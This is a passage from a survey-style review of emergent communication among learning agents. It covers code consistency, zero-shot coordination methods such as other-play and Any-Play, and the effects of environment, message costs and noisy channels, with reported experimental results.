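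The proof shows that discrimination permits inconsistent codes, but not that agents usually learn them. In experiments on pictures of coloured shapes, discrimination produced somewhat consistent codes, with 18% less variance within messages than random codes with groups of the same sizes. Reconstruction produced 48% less. However, agents trained to reconstruct the pictures identified the target among 41 candidates only 32% of the time, compared with 62% for agents trained to discriminate. On handwritten digits, the reconstruction-trained agents did better on both measures. The definition of consistency treats distance between inputs as a difference in meaning, which Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for data such as raw pixels.

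### Making shallow codes fail in training

Designers can keep the discrimination game but make shallow comparisons less useful. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the training images, with different changes for the sender and the receiver. The receiver had to find the target among 128 images, so chance was 0.8%. When trained without these changes, agents with separate vision networks succeeded 91.2% of the time on new photographs and 43.4% on noise. Training with the changes lowered their success on photographs to 81.5% but produced a better code, since their success on noise fell to exactly chance.

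Dessì and colleagues also compared the symbols with human labels for the photographs, because a failure on noise does not prove that symbols have sensible meanings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association was 0.58 for the agents trained on altered images and 0.50 for those trained without alterations. Some symbols covered recognisable categories that have no single English word, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors, while others were harder to describe. Showing the two agents different photographs had not been enough in the 2018 experiments, but the receiver there chose between only two images, which makes a crude comparison much more effective.

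Restricting the channel can also help. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which one agent sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, and the other has to find out two of these attributes by asking questions over two rounds. The agents trained on 80% of the 64 possible objects and always learned to answer perfectly for those, but their success on the rest depended heavily on the channel.

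| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

When the questioner and answerer had 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. Such a code has no pairs for new objects. When the questioner had 3 symbols and the answerer had 12, the questioner did convey which attributes it needed, but the meaning of an answer depended on the round and the question, and the experimenters found the code very hard to interpret.

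In the most restricted version, the answerer could not remember the previous round, so it could not give a symbol different meanings in different rounds. The questioner then always used one symbol to ask for shape, another for colour and the third for style. When asked about colour, the answerer always used its first symbol to mean blue. A person could work out this code and predict the conversation about an object the agents had never seen. Kottur and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the answerer, which sometimes gave a wrong answer to the right question.

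## Can an agent communicate with partners it was not trained with?

Agents that learn a perfect code from scratch usually can't use it with a partner from another training run, because the code each run produces depends on chance. Researchers test for this with cross-play: they train several pairs separately, then match the sender from one pair with the receiver from another. Self-play tests agents with the partners they trained with.

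### What chance alone predicts

Suppose three pairs, P, Q and R, train separately in a game with three equally likely states and three symbols. For states A, B and C, P's sender learns to send 1, 2 and 3; Q's sends 1, 3 and 2; and R's sends 2, 3 and 1. Each receiver interprets its own partner's symbols correctly every time. The table gives the share of states in which each combination of sender and receiver succeeds.

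| | Receiver from P | Receiver from Q | Receiver from R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender from P | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sender from Q | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Sender from R | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, 1, and the cross-play score is the average of the other six cells, 0.22.

With K states and K symbols, there are K! perfect codes. If training is equally likely to produce each of them, a stranger's symbol for any given state is equally likely to be any of the K, and the receiver reads only one of those as that state. Expected success is therefore 1/K, the same as guessing, which is 1/3 in this game. The 0.22 is lower only because three runs are a small sample. With two states, every pairing of strangers scores either 1 or 0, so a cross-play average from a few runs is unreliable.

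When some states are more common than others, a receiver can do worse by relying on a stranger's messages than by ignoring them. In the game where state A comes up 70% of the time, strangers with perfect codes average 0.5, while a receiver that ignored the messages would earn 0.7. Training in larger groups doesn't solve the problem by itself, because three agents who all meet may have to share a code, but another three can settle on a different one.

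### Other-play

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating well with a new partner without any joint training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe it as a problem for designers who work separately. In their example, several firms build self-driving cars that will meet in traffic situations nobody has foreseen. The firms can agree in advance on a learning rule, but not on the behaviour it produces.

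In their simplest example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and get 1 with the partners they trained with, but two strangers who do this match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would do much better to pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can both single out without shared names for the levers.

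Other-play is a training method that finds such choices. Self-play looks for the policies π¹ and π² that maximise the expected return J(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises

average over φ in Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where Φ is the set of the game's symmetries. Each symmetry φ relabels states, actions and observations in a way that leaves the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, a relabelling can move the partner's choice from one 1-point lever to any other, so choosing one of these levers is worth 1/9 on average. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so choosing that is worth 0.9. In practice, the training program gives each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every episode.

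Hu and colleagues prove that designers can't do better than this without shared labels. The argument runs as follows:

1. Relabelling both agents' policies in the same way leaves their return unchanged.
2. Relabelling only one agent at random therefore gives the same average return as relabelling both at random, independently of each other.
3. Designers who share no labels are in exactly this position, since a learning rule has no way to favour one labelling over another and must produce each version of a policy equally often.
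4. Other-play selects the policy with the highest average return under these conditions. If both designers use it, neither gains by switching to another rule, and no other rule that they could both settle on would earn more.

The main experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or number and try to build five stacks in order, for at most 25 points. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so its symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging five colours. Hu and colleagues added other-play to an existing learning method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), with and without an extra task of predicting whether a card is playable. They trained 12 agents in each condition.

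| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical and don't predict how well agents will play with unfamiliar partners. One SAD agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner it scored worst with took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. Other-play removed conventions like this, but the prediction task alone helped slightly more.

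Other-play also can't remove conventions that treat all colours alike. Among the agents trained with SAD and other-play, the worst partner used every colour hint to mean "play the fifth card". This convention is arbitrary, but swapping the colours doesn't change it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) tries to cover more cases by learning transformations that roughly preserve the score, including some that are not simple relabellings. Agents trained this way averaged 23.59 in Hanabi with transformed copies of themselves, which is an easier test than playing with strangers.

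Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two bots. The players averaged 15.75 with a bot trained using other-play and the prediction task, and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

### Why other-play leaves a symmetric channel unused

In a signalling game with free symbols and no shared labels, the symbols are as interchangeable as the nine levers. Two agents with a perfect code for the two-state game average 0.5 under other-play, because it swaps the partner's symbols in half the episodes, and they earn 0 in those and 1 in the rest. Babbling also earns 0.5. In the 70% game, babbling earns more than the code, so other-play trains the agents to ignore the channel.

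This holds for any number of symbols. After a random relabelling, every symbol is equally likely to arrive whatever the state is, so the receiver learns nothing about the state from a single message. By the proof above, its best policy with a partner it was not trained with is to take the action that suits the most common state, and a better learning algorithm would not change this.

*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) uses a small game that gives agents a safe alternative to relying on a code. The sender sees a cat or a dog. It can send 0 or 1 with no penalty, leave with a reward of 1, or lift a curtain to show the receiver the animal, which subtracts 5 from the reward. The receiver can leave with 0.5 or guess the animal, which earns both agents 10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. Agents that train together can agree that 1 means "cat" and earn 10 every time. Agents that did not train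 together average 0 if they rely on a code, because they interpret each other correctly only half the time. They earn 5 if the sender always lifts the curtain.

Agents that were not trained together can therefore communicate only if they share something besides the channel. Researchers have tried several options, including message costs that apply to all agents, a demonstration at the start of each episode, and recordings of the partner's community.

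### Unequal costs and unequal frequencies

Suppose sending symbol 1 in the two-state game carries no penalty, while sending symbol 2 may reduce each agent's reward by 0.1. The table shows the expected reward for each perfect code.

| States | Cost of symbol 2 | 1 for A, 2 for B | 2 for A, 1 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A 70% of the time | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally likely | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
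| A 70% of the time | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

One code is better than the other only in the last row. Unequal sending penalties distinguish the symbols, and unequal frequencies distinguish the states. A code matches symbols to states, so it takes both differences to make one code better. Two agents that were not trained together, each looking for the best code, will then both use the symbol with the lower penalty for the more common state.

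Agents can miss the better code because the worse one is also an equilibrium, and a pair stuck with it loses only 0.04 in self-play. But in cross-play, when a sender using the worse code is paired with a receiver using the better one, they never succeed, and they average −0.07 after the penalty for sending messages.

In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with messages that take energy to send. In their simplest task, the sender had to convey one of five intents by choosing one of ten actions. The intents occurred with frequencies of about 0.44, 0.22, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09. Training partners succeeded 97% of the time with or without an energy penalty. Agents that had not trained together succeeded 15% of the time without the penalty and 58% with it. Always guessing the most common intent would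 succeed 44% of the time.

The main experiment used simulated robot arms that signalled by moving their four joints. Agents couldn't immediately understand agents they had not trained with, so Bullard and colleagues trained a new observer on the movements of some arms and tested it on others. This is easier than zero-shot coordination, since the observer first learns from other members of the population. The observer received either the whole movement or only the energy it used.

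| Number of intents | Always naming the most common | Observer sees the movement | Observer sees only the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 75% | 97% |
| 5 | 44% | 37% | 76% |
| 10 | 34% | 30% | 61% |

The observer did worse when given the arms' movement than when given only the energy figure, even though the movement contains far more information. It evidently learned details specific to the arms it had watched and didn't discover that energy was what the arms had in common. Giving it only the energy removed the need to discover this.

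The next difficulty is that several messages may cost the same. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, kept the five intents but used 17 actions, with one cheapest action and four groups of four in which every action cost the same. Strangers should treat all the actions in a group as one message. Other-play can teach them to do this if the designer supplies the symmetries. Quasi-Equivalence Discovery, or QED, finds them by repeating four steps:

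1. Train several pairs separately.
2. Compare self-play with cross-play, and stop if the scores are about equal.
3. For each two runs, look for a relabelling that turns one policy into the other.
4. Add the relabellings to the list of symmetries and train new pairs with other-play.

Ordinary self-play agents scored 0.95 with their training partners and 0.24 with new ones. QED scored 0.93 with both, as did other-play when given the correct symmetries. When Bullard and colleagues kept only the best self-play runs, the score with new partners was 0.57. This is about what we would expect if the best runs all reserve the lowest-energy action for the most common intent and choose at random among actions that use equal energy. New partners would then agree on that intent and on a quarter of the rest, or 0.44 + 0.56 × ¼ = 0.58, assuming that receivers misread every action their training partner never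 used.

The experiment also confirmed that both conditions are necessary. QED's cross-play score dropped from 0.93 to 0.27 when messages had no cost, and to 0.20 when the intents were equally common, whether or not messages had a cost. These results come from a very small game and depend on a cost that every agent faces. Energy may be such a cost for robots, but a penalty that a designer adds during training is not, because another designer could add a different one.

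### Agreeing on a code during the episode

Agents that were not trained together can also agree on a code after they meet. Cope and Schoots designed a game for this in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021), and the published version, *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (2024), gives the same main results. A teacher and a student first see three items one at a time, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. The teacher alone then sees one of the items again and sends another symbol, and the student has to identify the item. If the teacher sends 4, 1 and 2 for the three items and then sends 1, the student should choose the second item. This works however the symbols are relabelled, because the student only has to match the last symbol to an earlier one.

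Ordinary training didn't produce this skill. Pairs learned a fixed code and had no need to pay attention to the demonstration, so they were always right with their partners and right 39% of the time with strangers, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Cope and Schoots tried two ways to make a fixed code fail during training:

- Channel permutation rearranges the five symbols at random in each episode. Strangers then succeeded 96% of the time.
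- Message mutation sometimes replaces a symbol in the demonstration with one that the teacher has not used. With replacement 30% of the time, strangers succeeded 98% of the time.

Cope and Schoots point out that permuting the whole channel is a form of other-play. The channel is as symmetric here as in the two-state game, but both agents can see what the first three symbols refer to, which gives them the common ground they need.

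The two methods teach somewhat different skills. With permutation, only the student learned to adapt, while the teacher kept its own code and ignored the one established in the demonstration. With mutation, both adapted, but the training program had to reward them explicitly for following the demonstration. When mutation replaced every symbol, however, teachers never learned to build a clear code, and success with strangers fell to 49%. The language was also very small, with three items and five symbols, and demonstrating every meaning would take much longer in a large one.

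### Learning an existing language from recordings

In *Learning Translations* (2024), Cope and McBurney study how a new agent can learn an established team's language in order to replace one of its members. The agent can't practise with the team, but beforehand it gets recordings of what speakers saw and said, and of what listeners saw and did.

The obvious method is behaviour cloning, which trains the newcomer to copy what the team members did. Cope and McBurney compare it with a method that first trains a separate team, with its own emergent code, in the same environment. For each recorded message from the original team, they work out what the newcomer would have said in the speaker's position. The newcomer then learns from these pairs of messages to translate in both directions.

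The copying and translating agents both matched the original team's performance in a simple grid world after 100 recorded episodes. When the recordings covered only part of the grid, only the copying agent did significantly worse. In a driving game, translation did better with few recordings, but copying overtook it as the number of recordings grew towards 1,000. That advantage disappeared when the game had a pit that experienced drivers avoided. The recordings then contained few examples of driving near the pit, while the translating agent had explored the environment for itself.

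The researchers also recorded 70 episodes in which a person controlled both cars, and treated each driver's actions as instructions from the other. A person then reached the goals much faster with the translating agent's instructions than with random ones. Instructions from the copying agent were no better than random. The test was small, and the researchers did the driving themselves, though they didn't know which agent was sending the messages.

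### Training with varied partners

Recordings don't help if the partner is completely unknown. Researchers can instead train an agent with many different partners, in the hope that it learns to adapt. Fictitious Co-Play does this by training a pool of agents separately, saving copies at different levels of skill, and then training a new agent to play well with all of them. Lucas and Allen report that it worked well with people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but that the method had no way to ensure that the pool was varied.

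The Any-Play method directly rewards variety in play. One agent receives a random number at the start of each game, and both agents earn a bonus if the partner can identify the number from the first agent's play. The first agent therefore develops many recognisable styles of play, and the partner learns to work with all of them. After training, designers use only the partner.

Lucas and Allen also tested agents with partners trained by different algorithms. Cross-play normally pairs agents from separate runs of the same algorithm, but real strangers may have learned by another method. They collected 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and had every pair play 2,500 games. One of the algorithms was off-belief learning, which trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. This prevents arbitrary conventions and leads separate runs to the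 same policy. The last column of the table covers partners from three algorithms not designed for zero-shot coordination.

| Training | Same algorithm, separate runs | Other algorithms | Partners not built for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with the prediction task | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| The same with other-play | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with the prediction task and Any-Play | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

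Off-belief learning had the best ordinary cross-play score and by far the worst score with partners from other algorithms. Its agents coordinate because they all learn the same policy, and training with a different algorithm need not produce that policy. Adding other-play raised the ordinary cross-play score by more than four points but left the score with other algorithms unchanged. For plain SAD agents, however, it raised the score with other algorithms from 7.3 to 12.2.

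These results don't contradict the theory behind other-play, which predicts success only when all designers adopt it. But they mean that a high score in ordinary cross-play is weak evidence that an agent is compatible with unfamiliar partners in general. Any-Play's lead is modest, and a score of 14.2 out of 25 does not indicate fluent cooperation. The scores also depend on the pool of agents, most of which came from closely related algorithms. A more varied pool might well have produced lower scores.

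Any-Play could also be sensitive to its settings. In the curtain game, all ten separately trained agents learned the safe policy when the first agent had four styles, the same as the number of actions it could choose from. With two, three, five or six styles, some pairs of agents that had not trained together failed.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not found a way for agents that were not trained together to communicate through fully interchangeable symbols, and the argument above gives no reason to expect one. Progress has come from changing what the agents share. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) lets agents communicate by sketching and finds that separately trained populations understand each other's sketches better when the training populations are larger. Unlike an arbitrary symbol, a drawing can resemble what it stands for, which presumably makes some drawings more natural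 choices than others.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that training with varied partners often fails to produce reliable coordination with new partners. They instead block parts of the state during training, which creates many variants of the environment and exposes agents to a wide range of imperfect partners. They report better results on several benchmarks, including with human partners.

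Unlike earlier agents, agents built on language models already share the meanings of words, even if they have never trained together. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that this can help. In one small card game with two equally good codes, programs written by different models nearly always succeeded together, because the models independently matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. Traditional zero-shot methods can't use such cues, so they take a safer option with a lower reward.

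In a version of the curtain game where the signal was a light bulb, shared words were not enough for models to coordinate. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" should mean the cat, while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it should mean the dog, and each treated its own choice as the usual or natural one. Mixed pairs scored well below the safe score of 5. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to show the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

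Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about general ability in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. Their agents write a policy as a program and improve it using only self-play. The agents achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners on two demanding benchmarks, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In Hanabi, they also received written conventions that human players use, and then did better than earlier methods with a bot they had not trained with. The two papers test different things. A capable agent can work out sensible play in a rich game, but it can't work out through ability alone which of two equally good codes an unfamiliar partner has chosen.

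In the light bulb game, the agents mainly needed to recognise this and take the safe option. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, they did so and consistently earned 5. But the same instruction made agents too cautious in games where they could have built a convention as they played, and they kept choosing the safe option. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to have the same fault.

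## Do the results hold from one environment to another?

Most experiments on emergent protocols use a single small game, so their results may depend on the details of that game. Researchers who changed the environment found changes in how much a communication channel helps, what the messages mean, how long they are, and whether agents learn to use them.

### Three robot tasks with two bits per decision

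In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera compared three tasks that differ in how strongly two simulated robots affect each other physically. Each task has four equally likely targets, and only one robot can see which is correct.

- A flying robot sees the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The two never touch, and the vehicle can't sense the goal until it is within 0.7 metres, so it depends on messages.
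- Two robot arms lift a bar and carry it to a target. They hold the bar only by friction, so each arm affects the other to some extent.
- Two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, so each constantly pushes and pulls the other.

At each decision, the robot that sees the target sends one of four symbols, or 2 bits. In one condition, a script chooses the symbol according to a fixed code, and the robots only have to learn to act. In another, the sender learns its own code from the receiver's gradients, as in DIAL. Chauhan and Bera also trained silent teams and teams with an ideal channel that had no limit on bits. Each condition had 25 training runs of 15 million steps. The table gives the average success rates.

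| Task | Physical coupling | Ideal channel | Scripted sender | Learned sender | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying robot and vehicle | None | 100% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Two arms and a bar | Partial | 98.4% | 93.6% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| Two humanoids and a box | Rigid | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The humanoids almost always succeeded without messages, which left little room for improvement. Chauhan and Bera attribute this to the handles, through which each robot can feel where the other is going. Alternatively, the robot that saw the target may have pulled the box there while its partner followed. Much of the earlier work on communication between simulated robots divides a single body among several agents, which couples them just as rigidly. If messages add nothing in such a task, that is weak evidence about their value elsewhere.

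With the arms, the scripted and learned senders had the same four symbols, so too little bandwidth can't explain the gap of 37.4 percentage points between them. Runs either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, which the averages don't show. Silent teams showed the same split, and the learned channel only moved a few more runs into the successful group.

Of three other learning methods, only RIAL narrowed the gap. It reached 69.1% with the arms, significantly better than silence but still 24.5 points below the scripted sender. A straight-through version of DIAL reached 48.6%, and a version of the original method with centralised training reached 53.1% in 11 runs. So some learned messages were useful in this task, but every learned sender that Chauhan and Bera tried did much worse than the script.

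The evidence that physical coupling explains these differences is weaker. The three tasks also differ in the agents' bodies and goals, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of coupling. In the arm task, Chauhan and Bera hid the bar and the partner's hand from the arm that couldn't see the target, so that it couldn't just follow the bar. But they didn't run the same task with both visible, so they didn't measure how much physical cues can replace messages.

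Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues made a similar comparison in their foraging game, where each agent sees the value of only one of the two items. They tested cases in which both values were high, so that neither agent could guess the answer from its own item. Agents succeeded 85% of the time when they could exchange messages but not see each other, 60% when they could see each other but not exchange messages, and 40% when they could do neither. Seeing a partner therefore partly made up for the lack of messages, which supports the idea behind the robot experiment, although in a much simpler world.

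### Starting with a receiver that listens

The learned sender may have done so badly with the arms because its channel could not express a useful code, because training failed to find one, or because training found one and then lost it. To tell these apart, Chauhan and Bera started new runs with the networks trained in the scripted condition. The receiver already acted on a four-symbol code, but the sender had never learned to choose symbols because the script had always chosen them.

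Success rose from 56.2% to 85.7%. Of the 25 runs, 16 improved, seven stayed the same and two got worse. The scripted sender was still 7.9 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance. A learned sender can evidently use four symbols to solve this task and keep its code through further training. Chauhan and Bera conclude that the obstacle is discovering such a code, which agrees with Eccles and colleagues' account of joint exploration.

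The 29.5-point gain is harder to interpret because it combines several advantages. The new runs inherited the movement skills of both arms and a receiver that listens, and their 15 million steps came on top of the 15 million that had trained those networks. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge this and base their conclusion on ruling out the other two explanations, not on the size of the gain. That reasoning is fair, but it leaves open whether ordinary runs would eventually discover a code if they had 30 million steps. Testing a silent team with the same inherited skills and extra training would help show how much of the gain came from messages.

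### Codes that relabelling could not translate

In the driving task, where the learned sender did well, Chauhan and Bera also tested the 25 runs in cross-play, with 600 pairings of agents that had not trained together. Agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with their training partners and 14.4% of the time with unfamiliar ones.

This is worse than the 24.2% that a scripted driver achieved by guessing a sector without any messages. It is also worse than if the codes had differed only in their names for the four sectors, since an unfamiliar agent's symbol would then be right about a quarter of the time. The learned codes mixed sector information with steering information, so a misread symbol may have sent the vehicle away from all four targets.

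The paper has a theorem that suggests a remedy. Under certain conditions, all the best codes for a task are the same apart from the labels on their symbols, although the labels may change with circumstances that both agents know. A translation table could then make strangers intelligible to each other. Chauhan and Bera tried two kinds of table:

- One table for the whole episode recovered 17.3% of the gap between training partners and strangers, which would raise success with strangers only to about 29%.
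- A separate table for each of four contexts within the episode recovered 14.7%.

A shuffled control, meant to remove any real correspondence between the codes, still recovered 8.6%, so these small gains may be partly an artefact. With 95% confidence, at least 77% of the gap remained after the best translation.

The result doesn't refute the theorem. Most episodes ended before they reached the later contexts, so one of the four tables relied on about nine steps of data and another on two. The theorem also applies only to the best possible codes, and only when the channel has too few bits for the best possible score. The scripted sender came within 0.1 points of a perfect score with 2 bits, so the driving task may not meet the second condition. But the experiment shows that codes from real training runs can differ by more than their labels. Methods such as other-play, which prepare an agent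 for relabelled versions of its partner, would not cover those differences.

All these results have considerable limits. Every run used some version of proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method that restricts the size of each update, and the three tasks all come from the same family of physics simulations. Chauhan and Bera say the most important open question is whether the results hold with other learning methods and longer training.

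### What the receiver needs to know

Another theorem in the same paper shows that when bits are scarce, the best message reports only what matters for the receiver's choice of action, which may be much less than the sender sees. In a small example that Chauhan and Bera solved exactly, a code designed to describe the state as accurately as possible lost 47% of the value of communicating. That figure applies only to their example, but the principle helps explain why the same learning method produces different vocabularies in different environments.

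In *Learning to cooperate*, Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020) trained pairs of agents on a five-by-five grid with walls in one of five layouts. The sender saw the goal and sent a single symbol at the start. The receiver saw that symbol and its own position throughout, and had to walk to the goal. Pairs came close to the best possible score in every layout.

Extra symbols helped up to about four in one layout and eight or nine in the others. These numbers roughly match how many routes a receiver needs to know to reach every goal by a shortest path. Several goals can lie along one route, so the sender doesn't need a separate symbol for each. When there were fewer symbols than routes, each symbol covered a region. In a layout with four rooms and four symbols, some symbols came to stand for single rooms, and in another layout with three symbols, one meant anywhere to the left of the centre. The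 receiver then searched the region until it found the goal.

Kajić and colleagues also trained teams with five senders, each contributing one symbol. When they replaced one sender's symbol with a random one, performance fell by 28% to 88%, depending on the sender. Some senders evidently conveyed much more useful information than others, even though they all shared the same reward.

A single message at the start isn't always enough to solve a maze. In *Over-communicate no more*, Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022) gave a listener a message of up to three symbols at the start of an episode and repeated it at every step. There were 125 possible messages for only four goals, but a listener that could see nothing except the message failed to solve the maze, even with a memory. It succeeded when the speaker could send a new symbol at each step. The listener needed new instructions as it moved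 because it didn't know where it was, whereas the receiver in the 2020 experiment always knew its location and could work out what "upper left room" required at each square.

Messages can also refer to things that are no longer visible. In a second foraging game from Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, two items appeared at different times while the agents stood still, and the agents then had to collect them in that order. They could exchange messages only when they stood on adjacent squares. Agents trained in groups of three succeeded 97.5% of the time, and a simple statistical model could predict better than chance, from their messages, when and where an item had appeared. The researchers warn that their training method, in which agents share no networks or gradients, may not work in harder environments such as robot control. The results with the two arms suggest this worry is reasonable,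 although those agents failed even though gradients passed between them.

### The cost of speaking

Most experiments don't penalize agents for long messages, and the messages can become very long. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a speaker to tell a listener which of 1,000 inputs it had received, using messages of up to 30 symbols. The most common input came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often. In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. The agents identified more than 99% of inputs, but their messages were generally long, and the most common inputs had the longest ones. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, no message needed more than three symbols, including the one that marks the end.

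Chaabouni and colleagues traced the cause to the listener. Untrained speakers did not tend to produce long messages, but a listener's network could tell long messages apart more easily. Training did not penalize the speaker for length, so nothing offset this advantage. When they added a penalty for longer messages, speakers began to use shorter messages for common inputs.

*LazImpa* (2020) combined a penalty of this kind with a listener that tries to guess the input before the message ends. The average message length fell from 29.6 symbols to 5.49. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) uses the initial absence of Zipf's law as its main example of how machine languages differ from human ones, and attributes the law's later appearance to these added pressures. The long codes therefore resulted from the experiment's incentives, and better incentives could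 remove them.

But a price on messages can also prevent communication from developing. Kalinowska and colleagues compared three arrangements in a maze where the speaker saw everything and the listener saw at most the three squares in front of it:

- When messages were free, agents learned to reach the goal, but the speaker sent a message at every step.
- When each message cost a fixed penalty of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, speakers sent few messages early in training, and very few pairs learned to solve the maze reliably. A penalty that started at zero and rose later avoided this, but by then the speakers had settled into talking at almost every step and hardly changed.
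- When the listener had to stand still for a step to ask for a message, agents solved the maze and also communicated sparingly.

A listener that could see a little of the maze asked an average of 2.06 times per episode, when it needed to ask only twice, once at each junction. A listener that could see nothing asked an average of 9.76 times, when it needed nine messages. The results were similar in two other mazes, though listeners that had to ask took slightly longer routes in some cases.

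The joint exploration problem probably explains much of the difference. At the start of training, a message doesn't help the speaker because the listener doesn't yet understand it. A fixed penalty reduces the speaker's reward for every message, even if the pair never reaches the goal, so the speaker quickly learns to stay silent. Standing still delays the reward by one step, which reduces it by only about 1% under the experiment's discount and makes no difference in an episode that fails anyway. The agents therefore had time to develop a code before it became worthwhile to send fewer messages.

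Pressure towards compact messages can even improve performance. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026) trained agents to drive through a simulated traffic junction without collisions. Messages were lists of numbers, and a term in the training objective, intended to make up about 1% of the total, encouraged agents to concentrate each message in a few of those numbers. Success rose from 74% to 90% with one existing communication method and from 76% to 96% with another. Two more methods also improved, while a fifth stayed at about 94% but learned faster. Zhang and colleagues suggest that compact messages leave agents with fewer possible codes to search through. They tested only one environment, and they measured how a message is spread over its numbers, not how many bits it needs.

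### Noise, lost messages and narrow channels

Real channels lose, distort and delay messages. The survey *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that most methods assume instant, reliable communication with unlimited bandwidth, which real systems rarely have. A code that works perfectly under these assumptions can fail badly when they don't hold.

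Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, measured this in a referential game with photographs. The speaker described the target in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the listener had to find it among 1,024 candidates. In some runs, a noisy channel blanked out each symbol with probability one half. The speaker never knew which symbols had been lost. The table shows how often agents found the target.

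| Training | Tested on a perfect channel | Tested with half the symbols blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect channel | 99% | 11% |
| Half the symbols blanked | 99% | 82% |

Agents trained with noise learned to spread information over the whole message, so the remaining symbols were usually enough. On a perfect channel, they did no worse than agents trained without noise, at least when training was demanding. But when agents trained with only 16 candidates and were tested with 1,024, those trained with noise did worse on a perfect channel, at 55% compared with 67%.

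The protection was also specific to the kind of noise. When Vital and colleagues added random disturbance to the images instead of the messages, success on a perfect channel fell to about 70% whether or not the agents had trained with noisy messages. Blanks are also a fairly mild form of noise, because the listener can see which symbols are missing. Swapping one symbol for another would be harder to deal with. Protection against noise is also in tension with brevity, because if every symbol in a short code is essential, losing any one of them can ruin the message.

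Another remedy is to send fewer messages. Liu and colleagues describe a method in which an agent sends a new message only if it differs enough from the previous one or if a set time has passed. The receiver keeps using the last message it got until that message expires. This reduces traffic and makes a lost message less harmful, because the receiver still has a recent one.

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, tested narrow channels in the battle game StarCraft. Their agents sent messages of ten numbers. The channel compressed each message to between two and eight numbers, and the receiver expanded it again with some loss. Performance fell as compression increased, but the agents could still learn the tasks. In a scenario where messages had helped most, teams with compressed messages still did much better than teams with none.

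How much messages helped again depended on the task. In the easiest StarCraft scenario, some teams did about as well without them. Pina and colleagues also used a game in which four agents chase two prey and the team is penalized whenever one agent tries to catch a prey alone. Messages weren't critical when the penalty was mild, but agents without them failed when it was higher. Similarly, the two rescuers gained most from a message when the penalty for splitting up was high. The ranking of methods also changed between tasks. In the prey game, two established communication methods earned positive rewards only with the mildest penalty. A third did well in that game but failed in one StarCraft scenario.

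Losses from a narrow channel may also grow with the length of a task. Chauhan and Bera prove that the total loss from compression grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps if the receiver's mistaken beliefs fade over time, but can grow with the square of that number if they persist. A code that seems good enough in a short game could therefore be inadequate in a longer one where errors persist.

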